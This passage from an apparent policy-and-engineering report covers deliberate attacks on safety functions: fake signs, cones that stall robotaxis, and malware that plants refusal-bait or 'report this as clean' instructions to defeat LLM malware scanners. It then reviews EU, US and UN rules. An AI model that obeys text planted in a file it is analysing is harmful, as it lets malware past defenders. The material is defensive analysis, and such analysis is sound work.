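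Other recent studies still measure success only on models. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) hides signs with light that people can't see and reports an average success rate of about 95 percent. Ji and colleagues report up to 90 percent for patches along the edges of signs, measured on models and printed signs. Neither figure measures how often a car would miss the sign. If the attack had a 95 percent chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, a car that remembers signs it has detected would miss the sign only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of the time.

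### Fake signs outside research

In September 2026, somebody in the German town of Haldensleben replaced a 50 km/h sign with a fake 70 km/h sign. A mobile speed camera further along the road was still set to 50 km/h and caught nearly 400 drivers in a weekend (Pujol, *Un faux panneau 70 km/h fait flasher plusieurs centaines d'automobilistes*, 2026). The town cancelled the fines, and the police were still looking for the culprits in mid-October (24matins, *En Allemagne, un faux panneau fait annuler 400 verbalisations*, 2026).

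Nothing suggests that the culprits were thinking of the cameras in cars. But a car that relied on its camera would presumably also have shown 70, and its speed warning would not have gone off at 65. Autonomous Vehicle International describes speed assistance as combining camera and GPS data, and a car with an up-to-date map would at least have had a limit of 50 to compare with the sign. The EU's legal minimum doesn't require such a map.

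In Arizona, video creator Jason Carr got Waymo's driverless cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. According to Carscoops, the shirt worked from both the pavement and the road, but less reliably at night. Carr suspected that the cars mistook him for a construction worker holding up a sign, which would make stopping a sensible response. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in an AI incident database, classed the stunt as a hazard because it could plausibly have led to harm but had not.

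Both cases support the sceptics who expect attackers to use the easiest method that works. A calculated pattern is worth the effort only to someone who wants to mislead cars without people noticing. The sign in Haldensleben misled people too, and anyone could read Carr's T-shirt. A defence that searches for calculated patterns would have missed both.

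## Safety responses set off on purpose in robotaxis and malware scanners

Jason Carr stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by wearing a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign. Other people have stopped them with real traffic cones. The sensors correctly detected the cones, and a car should keep clear of cones. An adversary can use such a safety function without defeating it, by supplying the condition that triggers it.

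### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how two members of Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous anti-car group, put a cone on the bonnet of an empty taxi. The car's lights began to flash and it stayed where it was. They planned for it to stay there until someone removed the cone. The group had done this dozens of times in a few months. Neither company answered questions about why a cone disables its cars.

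The activists objected to companies using their city as a testing ground, and they thought a cone on an expensive machine would make a funny picture. They also timed the protest to an upcoming vote by California's Public Utilities Commission on letting Waymo and Cruise carry passengers at all hours (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Cruise replied that the protest had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion. In August the commission approved the expansion three to one.

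Safe Street Rebel told its followers to make sure a car was empty before stopping it with a cone. That protected passengers, but not other people who needed the road. The city's fire chief had counted 66 incidents with driverless taxis since May 2022, including some in which they blocked fire engines. None of her examples involved a protester, but a car stopped by a cone can also block a fire engine. The activists had themselves accused the taxis of delaying buses and emergency vehicles.

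Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, studied why ordinary objects make driverless cars behave dangerously, for example by stopping suddenly. Wan told NPR that this happens partly because developers deliberately make the software as cautious as possible, since a safety violation would be very serious, and so it sometimes fails to drive normally when the road is safe. Wan's research used open-source data, so it does not explain what Waymo's or Cruise's own software did.

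### The Denver incidents

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. By late November, it had counted at least 30 times that someone threw eggs at its cars, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). A company investigator reported seven of these incidents to the police, who believe one man was responsible for all seven. The man stops his own car in front of a taxi, places orange cones around the taxi so that it won't move, throws the eggs and drives away. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the taxis treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter.

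Nobody has identified the man, and his motive is unknown. His car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo. He may be a driver who fears losing work to driverless taxis, but the registration is weak evidence of that.

The Denver district attorney's office has not charged the man who has been egging Waymo's robotaxis. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman said. Waymo disagrees, because it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. The office is still collecting evidence of possible damage and plans to work with the City Attorney on a legal way to stop the man. Officials were still investigating on 3 December, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

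If that sum covers all 30 episodes, removing the egg cost about $67 per episode. If it covers only the seven in the police report, the figure is about $286. The stops themselves also lost Waymo fares and delayed its customers, but the published reports don't estimate those losses. A false activation of this kind leaves nothing that a prosecutor could show a court as damage, so someone who used only the cones might be even harder to charge.

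A more accurate detector would not solve the problem, because the cars already recognise the cones correctly. They cannot determine who placed them, since road crews, police officers and vandals all use the same orange cones. Suppose Waymo's cars in Denver encountered 10,000 genuine arrangements of cones during the weeks in which the man set up 30 false ones. Only 0.3 percent of the arrangements would then be false, and a car that ignored cones so that he could not stop it would be wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

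On 20 September, a driverless Waymo entered a Denver street market while vendors were setting up their stalls, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market*. The organisers said it had driven around the barricades. A local television station reported that someone had moved the barricades aside for vendors, and that the car had followed a vendor past a "Road Closed" sign. Nobody was hurt, but on either account the car should have stopped for the closure and didn't. Making the cars less cautious about cones and barriers would thwart the man with the eggs, but it would also cause more incidents like this one.

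### For whom a stopped car is safe

In May 2026, two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco late at night while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, and the vandals shattered the windscreen in front of him. He thought his life was in danger. The police classed the attack as "malicious mischief". Barmann (2026) recounts it in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* and criticises Waymo for having done little about the risk to passengers.

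A stopped car protects the people in front of it, including any who are attacking it. Putting those people first is normally right, because a moving car can kill a pedestrian and a stationary one rarely hurts its passengers. But it is right only when the car's motion is the main danger. During the attack on Watson, the main danger to him came from the two people outside. A human taxi driver might have sounded the horn or reversed away, and would at least have recognised the attack.

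Letting the car push through people who block it would be risky. A crowd around a taxi may be protesters, football supporters or passers-by helping someone who has fallen, and software that misclassified them as attackers could injure them. Giving the passenger control would also be risky because a frightened or drunk passenger might order the car to drive at pedestrians. A horn and a staff member who can watch the car's cameras and answer at once carry much less risk. A remote driver could also move the car if there was a clear way out. The horn and the staff member might not have freed Watson, but he had no working version of either.

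Stopping a robotaxi can also endanger people outside it. An empty car that stops for a crowd avoids hitting anyone, but people in the crowd can then set it on fire. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymos in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that no passengers or employees were hurt, but the police warned that the burning batteries gave off toxic gases that could harm emergency crews and anyone nearby.

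The man in Denver can stop only one car at a time, and the largest stoppages so far had no adversary. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos caused gridlock because they could not get through junctions where the traffic lights had failed. On 4 July 2026, they stopped in traffic lanes after the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that they had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, and called on the state to require proof that such cars can cope with big events before companies deploy them there. Waiting may have been the safe choice for each car, but when a whole fleet stops for the same reason, the result resembles a common-cause failure that can leave streets impassable to ambulances.

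### Malware that makes a scanner refuse

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. Software extracts the text from a file and sends it to a model, which assesses whether the code looks malicious or explains to an analyst what it does. The model's developer has usually trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. Refusing is safe in a chatbot, where the danger would come from the answer, but in a scanner it leaves the file unexamined. An attacker who plants a forbidden request in a malicious file is trying to trigger a refusal when none is needed (a false activation) so that the scanner fails to detect the malware (a missed demand).

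In June 2026, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported this tactic in a campaign that security researchers call Hades. The Slovak security company ESET summarises two investigations of what appears to be the same campaign. The attackers had published malicious packages (bundles of ready-made code) in PyPI, a public collection that Python programmers download from. The security company Socket found that the attackers had put false system instructions and text likely to trigger a refusal before the harmful code. Another company, StepSecurity, found instructions for any model reading the file to report the package as clean.

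An attacker can use text to tell the model what to conclude, which is ordinary prompt injection, or to provoke a refusal. These are different attacks, though they can appear in the same campaign. A successful injection makes the scanner return a false verdict, while a refusal leaves it with no verdict, which is easier to notice provided that somebody has decided what the scanner should do next. ESET also describes a package in which the attacker repeated a harmless phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's capacity before it reached the malicious part.

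In August, ESET found another attempt in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that delivers further malware. Someone had added a comment containing a request that models are trained to refuse. Computers skip comments when they run code, so the text was there only to be read. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

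A malware scanner can count as a safety-critical function because of the organisations this group targets. UAC-0099 typically attacks transport and energy organisations, according to Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. Researchers have also seen it break into networks and pass suitable targets on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The intruders at Petro Rabigh likewise entered through the business network, months before their malware reached the safety controllers. A scanner that misses the first file at an energy company may therefore contribute to physical harm much later, though nothing published about GuardBreaker describes such harm.

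The evidence in both cases is about what the attackers intended. ESET writes that UAC-0099 "aimed to" make a scanner stop, but names no product that did. According to the headline about Hades, the campaign "tricks" AI scanners, but ESET's summary of the investigations doesn't identify any scanner that the packages got past. The comment does suggest that UAC-0099 expected its target to use an AI system for defence. The group had also checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks, so it is clearly interested in how defenders work. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so UAC-0099 may have tried it without knowing whether it would work.

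### What Cisco Talos measured

Some malware contains ordinary language meant to influence an AI system that analyses the file. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines four families of such malware, represented by 84 samples that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of runs.

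The earliest of the four, a short script that Talos calls FRUITSHELL, contained a two-line comment meant to assure AI systems that the file was harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four sources. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so whoever wrote them had copied only the comment. The copying shows that the idea appeals to attackers, but not that it works. People who had tested the wording would probably have changed it.

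The 35 percent figure describes the best techniques, so an attacker who copies an old comment from someone else's script should expect to do worse, while one who privately tests several versions and keeps the most successful should expect to do about as well. The figure also covers any result that favoured the attacker, so it is not a refusal rate and can't show how often GuardBreaker would have worked. A scanner's other tools may still catch a file that misleads the model, but a company that lets the model decide alone would miss about a third of the files that use the best techniques.

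Running the model several times might help. If each run had an independent 35 percent chance of being misled, the chance that three runs would all be misled is

0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percent.

A pipeline that blocked a file whenever any of three runs called it malicious would then catch almost 96 percent of these files. But the runs may not be independent. If the model misses the same 35 percent of files every time, repeating the test won't catch any more of them. Repeating the test also raises the number of false alarms. A model that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files in a single run would wrongly block almost 3 percent if a flag in any of three independent runs were enough.

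Malware authors routinely compress or encrypt their code to hide it from analysts, but text meant for a language model has to appear in plain language. Fetterman sees this as a weakness of the attack and concludes that such text is always detectable. Talos searches for it and treats it as a sign of malware.

"Always detectable" slightly overstates the case, because software has to recognise the text as well as find it, and the wording can vary. Some innocent files, such as examples in a course on AI security, also contain similar text. Still, an ordinary printer installer has no reason to contain text instructing an AI system to ignore it. Planting the text gives the attacker at best about a one-in-three chance of misleading the model, and it gives defenders a clue that the file would not otherwise contain.

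These attacks also remain rare. Talos's 84 samples cover a year and a half, while Cisco Talos (2025) says its antivirus service finds 85,000 malicious files every day. For Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 samples of malware that involve AI in any way, a much broader category. They found only 12 on computers their company protects and concluded that most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. That is a good reason not to rush to redesign every scanner, but UAC-0099's script came from a real attack, and deciding in advance how a scanner should treat a refusal takes little effort.

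### When doing nothing is safe

Stopping a car is usually safe because the car's motion is the main danger. The Triton shutdowns were safe for the same reason, since the danger lay in the process that the controllers stopped. A malware scanner deals with a danger that comes from somewhere else, so if it does nothing, the malware is still there. The attack on Watson was dangerous because it put the taxi in a similar position to the scanner, where the threat came from outside and the car's inaction left it in place.

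| | Robotaxi | AI malware scanner |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A cone, or a person in the way | Text that the model is trained to refuse |
| What the system then does | Stops | Returns no verdict |
| Where the danger usually comes from | The moving car | The file |
| Who is harmed by inaction | A passenger under attack, or people who need the road | Whoever opens the file |
| Whether the trigger is a sign of attack | Rarely, since most cones are genuine | Often, since ordinary software seldom contains such text |

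The difference in the last row makes the scanner's problem easier to solve than the car's. A car has to obey a cone even if it might be a trick, but a scanner doesn't have to obey text inside a file. Fetterman recommends building scanners to treat such text as evidence, never as an instruction. Designers can also treat a refusal itself as a reason to suspect the file, though they wouldn't want a car to treat every encounter with roadworks as a reason for suspicion.

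A scanner has no safe state if a refusal lets the file through. The pipeline around the model can add one by holding every file that has no verdict, so that nobody can open it. This is equivalent to stopping the car, and an attacker can likewise trigger it on purpose. ESET warns that attackers might steer AI systems towards steps that need a person's approval and exploit the delay.

### What a pipeline should do without a verdict

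ESET advises companies to find out what happens when their scanner refuses or fails to finish, and says that a missing answer must lead to further checks. It also argues that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe. ESET sells layered security products, so it benefits from this advice, but the reasoning holds without it. A pipeline that followed it could work like this:

1. The software records a refusal, a timeout or an empty answer as "no verdict", a separate result that never counts as "clean". It holds the file.
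2. If the model timed out or returned nothing, the software tries once more, because an overloaded server is the likeliest cause. It doesn't simply repeat a refusal, since the same text would probably provoke another one.
3. A conventional program searches the file for language addressed to an AI system. If it finds any, the pipeline blocks the file and lets the sender appeal.
4. For the remaining files, the software removes the comments, which have no effect when the code runs, and asks the model again. At the same time it runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and watches what it does.
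5. A person examines whatever is still unresolved.

The second opinion should come at least partly from something other than a language model. ESET recommends using several models, which helps when one makes a mistake that the others don't. But developers train most models to refuse much the same dangerous requests, so text that makes one refuse is likely to make the others refuse too. Refusal is probably the most predictable behavior these models share, so relying on several of them risks a common-cause failure. A sandbox avoids this problem because it doesn't read the comment. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Markovic that some of the older methods may be "more economical, easier to implement, and more reliable" than complex models.

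Malware can also evade the sandbox by checking whether it is being monitored and running harmlessly until it is released. UAC-0099's interest in analysis tools suggests that the group would try this. The methods are worth combining because they fail for different reasons. An attacker would need one file that gets past the text search, the model and the sandbox, and the words that might stop the model from analyzing the file make it easier for the text search to find.

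A refused file should also get closer attention than one that timed out, because many harmless files are large enough to cause a timeout, but few scripts contain a request for help with a weapon. Exceptions such as software for a biology laboratory or a collection of test questions for AI developers are predictable, and an organisation that handles such files can keep a list of trusted sources.

### The cost of human review

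Sending every unread file to a person as a precaution can quickly become unaffordable. Suppose a large security company passes 85,000 files a day to a model, a figure taken from the number of malicious files that Talos's antivirus service finds. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to examine a file and works eight hours a day. If the model gives no verdict on 1 percent of the files, 850 of them need review. That takes 850 × 15 = 12,750 minutes, or about 213 hours, a full day's work for 27 people. The table shows how the review workload changes with the share of files that get no verdict, and how it changes if the automatic steps resolve nine out of ten of those files first. The shares and the review time are assumptions.

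| Files with no verdict | Number a day | Reviewers if a person checks them all | Reviewers if automatic steps resolve 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85 | 3 | 1 |
| 1% | 850 | 27 | 3 |
| 5% | 4,250 | 133 | 14 |

At the 1 percent rate, a hospital that scans 500 new files a day would have only five to review, which would take 75 minutes. The smaller organisation's difficulty is finding someone who can examine malicious code at night. ESET suggests that organisations without their own security staff hire a company to do this, another service it has an interest in recommending.

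An attacker can also raise the share on purpose by flooding the pipeline with files, because planting text takes little effort. Most of these files would probably be near copies of each other, like the nine scripts with FRUITSHELL's comment. If the pipeline groups files that contain the same planted text, one reviewer can review a whole group in 15 minutes. Without grouping, 1,000 files would take 250 hours to review, and a more dangerous file could wait in the same queue for days.

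Reviewers also become less careful when almost everything they see is harmless. A reviewer who has found nothing in the last 300 files may start releasing files unread, much as plant operators bypass a safety function that trips too often. A rule that automatically releases files after a day in the queue would also let unread files through, so an attacker would only have to wait.

Holding a file indefinitely can also do harm. Most documents and programs can wait until morning, but a hospital may urgently need an update that fixes a flaw intruders are already using. If the scanner returns no verdict and the update is held, the hospital stays exposed to that flaw because the update might be malicious. Someone on duty then needs the authority to release it after confirming the supplier's digital signature and seeing how the update behaves in the sandbox.

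## What EU, US and vehicle rules require against deliberate attack

The law requires companies that sell cancer detectors or cars to plan for attackers, whereas a company that sells a malware scanner can largely decide for itself what happens when the scanner returns no verdict.

| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | US device law, section 524B | UN Regulation No. 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must expect an attacker | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The maker of a medical device that can connect to the internet | The vehicle manufacturer |
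| Attacks it names | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks | None specific to AI | More than 60 examples, none specific to AI |
| Evidence | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | Security documents in the application to sell the device | A risk assessment, test results and a certificate for the company's security management |
| Who checks | An outside body or the provider itself, depending on the system | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A national approval authority or its technical service |
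| Applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Now | Now |

None of the three sets a maximum attack success rate.

### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. A cancer detector would usually qualify this way, as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or decisions on public benefits. A welfare score therefore qualifies too.

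The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the new Article 3(14), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines the intended purpose. According to the preamble, functions intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance are not safety functions.

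Describing a function as a convenience should not keep it out of the high-risk category if its failure would endanger people, although a provider might try this. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way, and warns that a product's AI can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose.

Those guidelines are the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission's consultation on them ran from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. No final version appears to have been published yet. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

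The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components, 12 months later than planned. A provider can keep selling a model that it launched before the deadline without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This could discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigns an old detector to resist a new attack may have to bring the whole system into compliance.

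Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the Omnibus, machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For cars, Article 109, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, requires the Commission only to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes certain later rules. Medical devices remain under the Act, but the Commission can limit individual requirements, including Article 15, where device law already gives equal protection.

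### Attacks that Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) treats errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and "resilient" against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses in them to change what they do or how well they do it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the first duty, robustness, covers unintentional causes and the second, cybersecurity, covers deliberate ones.

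They also point out that the duty about attacks lacks the words "as possible", which suggests a slightly lower standard. They attribute this to a provider having more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. On this reading, the Act is stricter about a tumour detector's one-in-a-million chance error than about an attacker's pattern that makes the detector miss tumours nine times out of ten.

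Providers must take technical measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion attacks), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", a term the Act doesn't define. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with a pre-trained component that a developer then uses in training. Changing the weights of a finished model in a hospital would instead fall under the general duty. Prompt injection isn't listed, but it fits well within the Act's description of adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

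The Act's paragraph on errors calls for technical and organisational measures, but its paragraph on attacks mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues think another duty partly fills this gap. The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff follow the provider's instructions.

Outside bodies assess many high-risk products, though the Omnibus confirms that some manufacturers may rely on official standards instead. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems. The supplier of a welfare score would therefore judge for itself whether the score resists manipulation well enough.

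### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

The EU relies on technical standards for the details Article 15 leaves open. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has accepted and published), the law presumes that its system complies. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft standard for attacks, prEN 18282, covers the attacks named in Article 15, adds organisational measures, and provides "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions.

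The draft appeared in May 2026 and was open for public comment until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It is not yet a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by then. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements.

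To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. They would then deal with comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If prEN 18282 takes this route, an expert's objection that a test ignores adaptive attackers may not be addressed until the second edition. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

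A system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected products, also counts as meeting those of Article 15 where the two overlap. According to the AI Act's preamble, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the risk assessment for such a system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars. Its first supporting standard came out only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

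### Medical devices in the United States

Congress added section 524B to the law on medical devices in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which the AHA's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) describes as devices that can connect to the internet and can be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Before selling one, the maker must show "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The maker must also list the device's software components and have a plan for weaknesses found after sale.

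The FDA sets out the evidence it wants in guidance, which it finalised in June 2025 and replaced in February 2026 with the current version, FDA (2026). This covers device design, labelling and the documents a maker should submit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the revision as minor, made mainly to match new quality management rules. The guidance contains recommendations, while the legal duty comes from the statute.

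Section 524B doesn't mention attacks on AI. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that makers should consider. The agency issued the draft for comment, and even a final version would not be binding. The maker of a cancer detector therefore has a legal duty to keep the device secure, but has to look to nonbinding guidance to learn whether that includes resisting a scan that a clinic altered before submitting it. A maker who thinks of security as keeping intruders out could easily miss that attack.

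### Cars and what they see

Vehicle manufacturers in countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) need two approvals. An authority first certifies the company's system for managing security, for at most three years. It then approves each type of vehicle, after checking the manufacturer's risk assessment and testing a sample vehicle. The manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its defences still work. Of the three sets of rules, this one deals most directly with adaptive attackers, because it requires these yearly checks on defences that may no longer be good enough. The regulation does not cover Waymo's taxis in San Francisco or Denver, because the United States doesn't apply it.

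The manufacturer must consider every threat on a long list, along with "any other relevant risk". The list includes employees who abuse their access, falsified mileage and speed data, and changed settings for brakes and airbags. Traffic signs, cameras and machine learning are not on the list. A 2023 amendment improved the explanations and examples of "spoofing", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), but these still concern forged messages, such as false satellite positions or signals from other vehicles.

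The best argument that the regulation covers altered signs is an example near the end of the list, of someone using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. Like a sticker on a stop sign, the magnet leaves the electronics intact and changes what they measure. However, UNECE classes the magnet attack as physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and it defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", which a road sign is not. The prescribed defence against the magnet is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not protect a sign beside a public road.

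Elsewhere, the regulation suggests a more useful defence, which is to compare data from different sources to counter attempts to circumvent a vehicle's monitoring systems. For a fake speed limit like the one in Haldensleben, the second source could be a map.

*Automotive Imaging Systems*, from the industry group MIPI Alliance, argues that the regulation makes it essential to protect cameras, but the examples it takes from the list concern hardware tampering. European officials are aware of the danger, since the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has published a report on AI in self-driving cars that covers adversarial examples and physical attacks.

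Since the research is public, "any other relevant risk" probably includes altered signs. But the authority concentrates its tests on the risks that the manufacturer rated high in its own assessment. If the manufacturer rates altered signs as a low risk, the authority may approve the car without testing it on them.

### Who is an unauthorised third party

Article 15 covers a wide range of attacks but describes the attacker narrowly, as an unauthorised third party who exploits a vulnerability in the system. The Act's preamble adds the word "malicious". This description fits a stranger who breaks into a hospital's network, but most of the actual or potential attackers in the earlier cases had some legitimate access. No court has interpreted this wording, because the requirements don't apply yet.

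| | Third party? | Unauthorised? | Exploits a vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic alters scans it sends to an insurer's model | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A hospital alters scans for its own model | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| An official edits an applicant's data | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful |
| A protester puts a cone on a driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Whether someone who alters medical images is a third party depends on who runs the model. If an insurer runs it, a clinic that submits altered scans is plainly a third party. The clinic has permission to submit scans, but not falsified ones. A hospital that alters scans for a model it runs itself is the deployer, so it is not a third party in the ordinary sense, which excludes both the provider and the deployer.

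This could leave a gap. If the duty on errors covers only unintentional causes, as Nolte and colleagues propose, it doesn't cover a hospital's deliberate alteration. The general duty on attacks doesn't cover it either if the hospital is not a third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 more broadly, as requiring a system to keep working when "users or third parties" deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. The wording gives this view some support, because the sentence about adversarial examples doesn't specify who makes them. This view is also more practical, because a detector receives the same pixels whoever altered them, so a provider could hardly build a defence that works only against third parties.

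The official is the hardest case for Article 15. Colombian municipalities ran the poverty register, so an official who edited answers for the mayor's party was arguably acting as the deployer. On the other hand, an employee who falsifies records may be acting outside any authority the office could give. Even then, the official may not have exploited a vulnerability, since the software correctly calculated a score from false answers.

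Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if a model without AI replaced the AI model. Colombia's formula contained no AI and the fraud worked anyway, so the measures against AI-specific attacks would not apply. The general duty to secure the system would still apply, for example by keeping records of who changed an answer. The more important defence, having different people conduct interviews and enter data, is organisational, and Article 15 doesn't require the provider to supply it. UN Regulation No. 155, by contrast, explicitly lists abuse of privileges by staff.

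The protester with the cone is clearly an unauthorised third party, and stopping the car alters its performance. It is less clear that the protester exploits a vulnerability, because the car recognises a real cone and responds as its designers intended. Nolte and colleagues borrow a definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The car's response to cones fits that definition, because it lets any passer-by make the car unavailable. A judge might still hesitate to call the car's caution a weakness. In Europe the question would also arise only indirectly, since Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars.

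### Whether the law should set a level of protection

None of the three sets of rules specifies an exact level of protection. The EU requires an "appropriate" level, US law requires a "reasonable assurance", and the UN regulation requires "proportionate" measures.

Nolte and colleagues argue that lawmakers could not demand complete protection because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. An open term also lets the requirement rise with the state of the art, which providers must take into account under the Act, and vary with a system's purpose. A fixed level could do harm if it forced a hospital to accept a detector that resists rare attacks but misses more tumours in ordinary use. Attackers would also know how strong an alteration has to be to exceed what the provider tested.

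The first objection to the Act's vague wording is that it makes the law hard to predict. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough, and that it is uncertain how much detail the standards will add. A provider that doesn't know what is required may spend too little on robustness, and an authority that doesn't know will struggle to prove a violation. Vague rules also let providers choose tests that suit them. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another. A provider could likewise test only against old attacks and report excellent results. Patients and welfare applicants, who have no say in the choice of tests, would bear the consequences.

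The objections apply more strongly to leaving the test method open than to leaving the required level of robustness open. The EU could let the acceptable attack success rate differ between systems that detect cancer and systems that score welfare claimants, and still require every provider to state its threat model, test against an adaptive attacker and report the result. The UN regulation already does part of this. It sets no common level, but each approval authority must tell the others what minimum performance it requires, and they can object before it grants its first approval. The EU's standard could do something similar for AI if its "objective criteria" turn out to cover the method of attack as well as the list of defences.

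## Design principles that follow from expecting an attack

The rules in force leave most design decisions to the manufacturer. A designer who expects an attack has to assume that somebody will look for an input that defeats the system, find it and use it again. Seven principles follow from this assumption, and none requires a model that never fails, which nobody knows how to build.

### Keep the safety function separate from what it guards

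If an attacker can make the main system misbehave, the part that prevents harm must not fail for the same reason. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders could reach the safety controllers through the plant's network, so one intrusion threatened both the process and the controllers meant to keep it safe.

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a well-known design for keeping the two apart, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs best. A second controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. Simple decision logic monitors the system and switches to the second controller before the system reaches a condition from which that controller could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight software has a backup based on the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

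The decision logic doesn't have to check whether the complex controller is working properly. Suppose AI software drives a shuttle at 10 metres per second, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The braking distance is v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres. If the decision logic takes 0.2 seconds to react, the shuttle travels another 2 metres before braking. The decision logic can therefore leave the AI in control while the nearest obstacle ahead is more than 12 metres away, and switch to the simple controller, which brakes, at 12 metres. An attacker who had taken over the driving software could not make the shuttle hit a stationary obstacle in its path, provided that the distance sensor and the brakes still worked.

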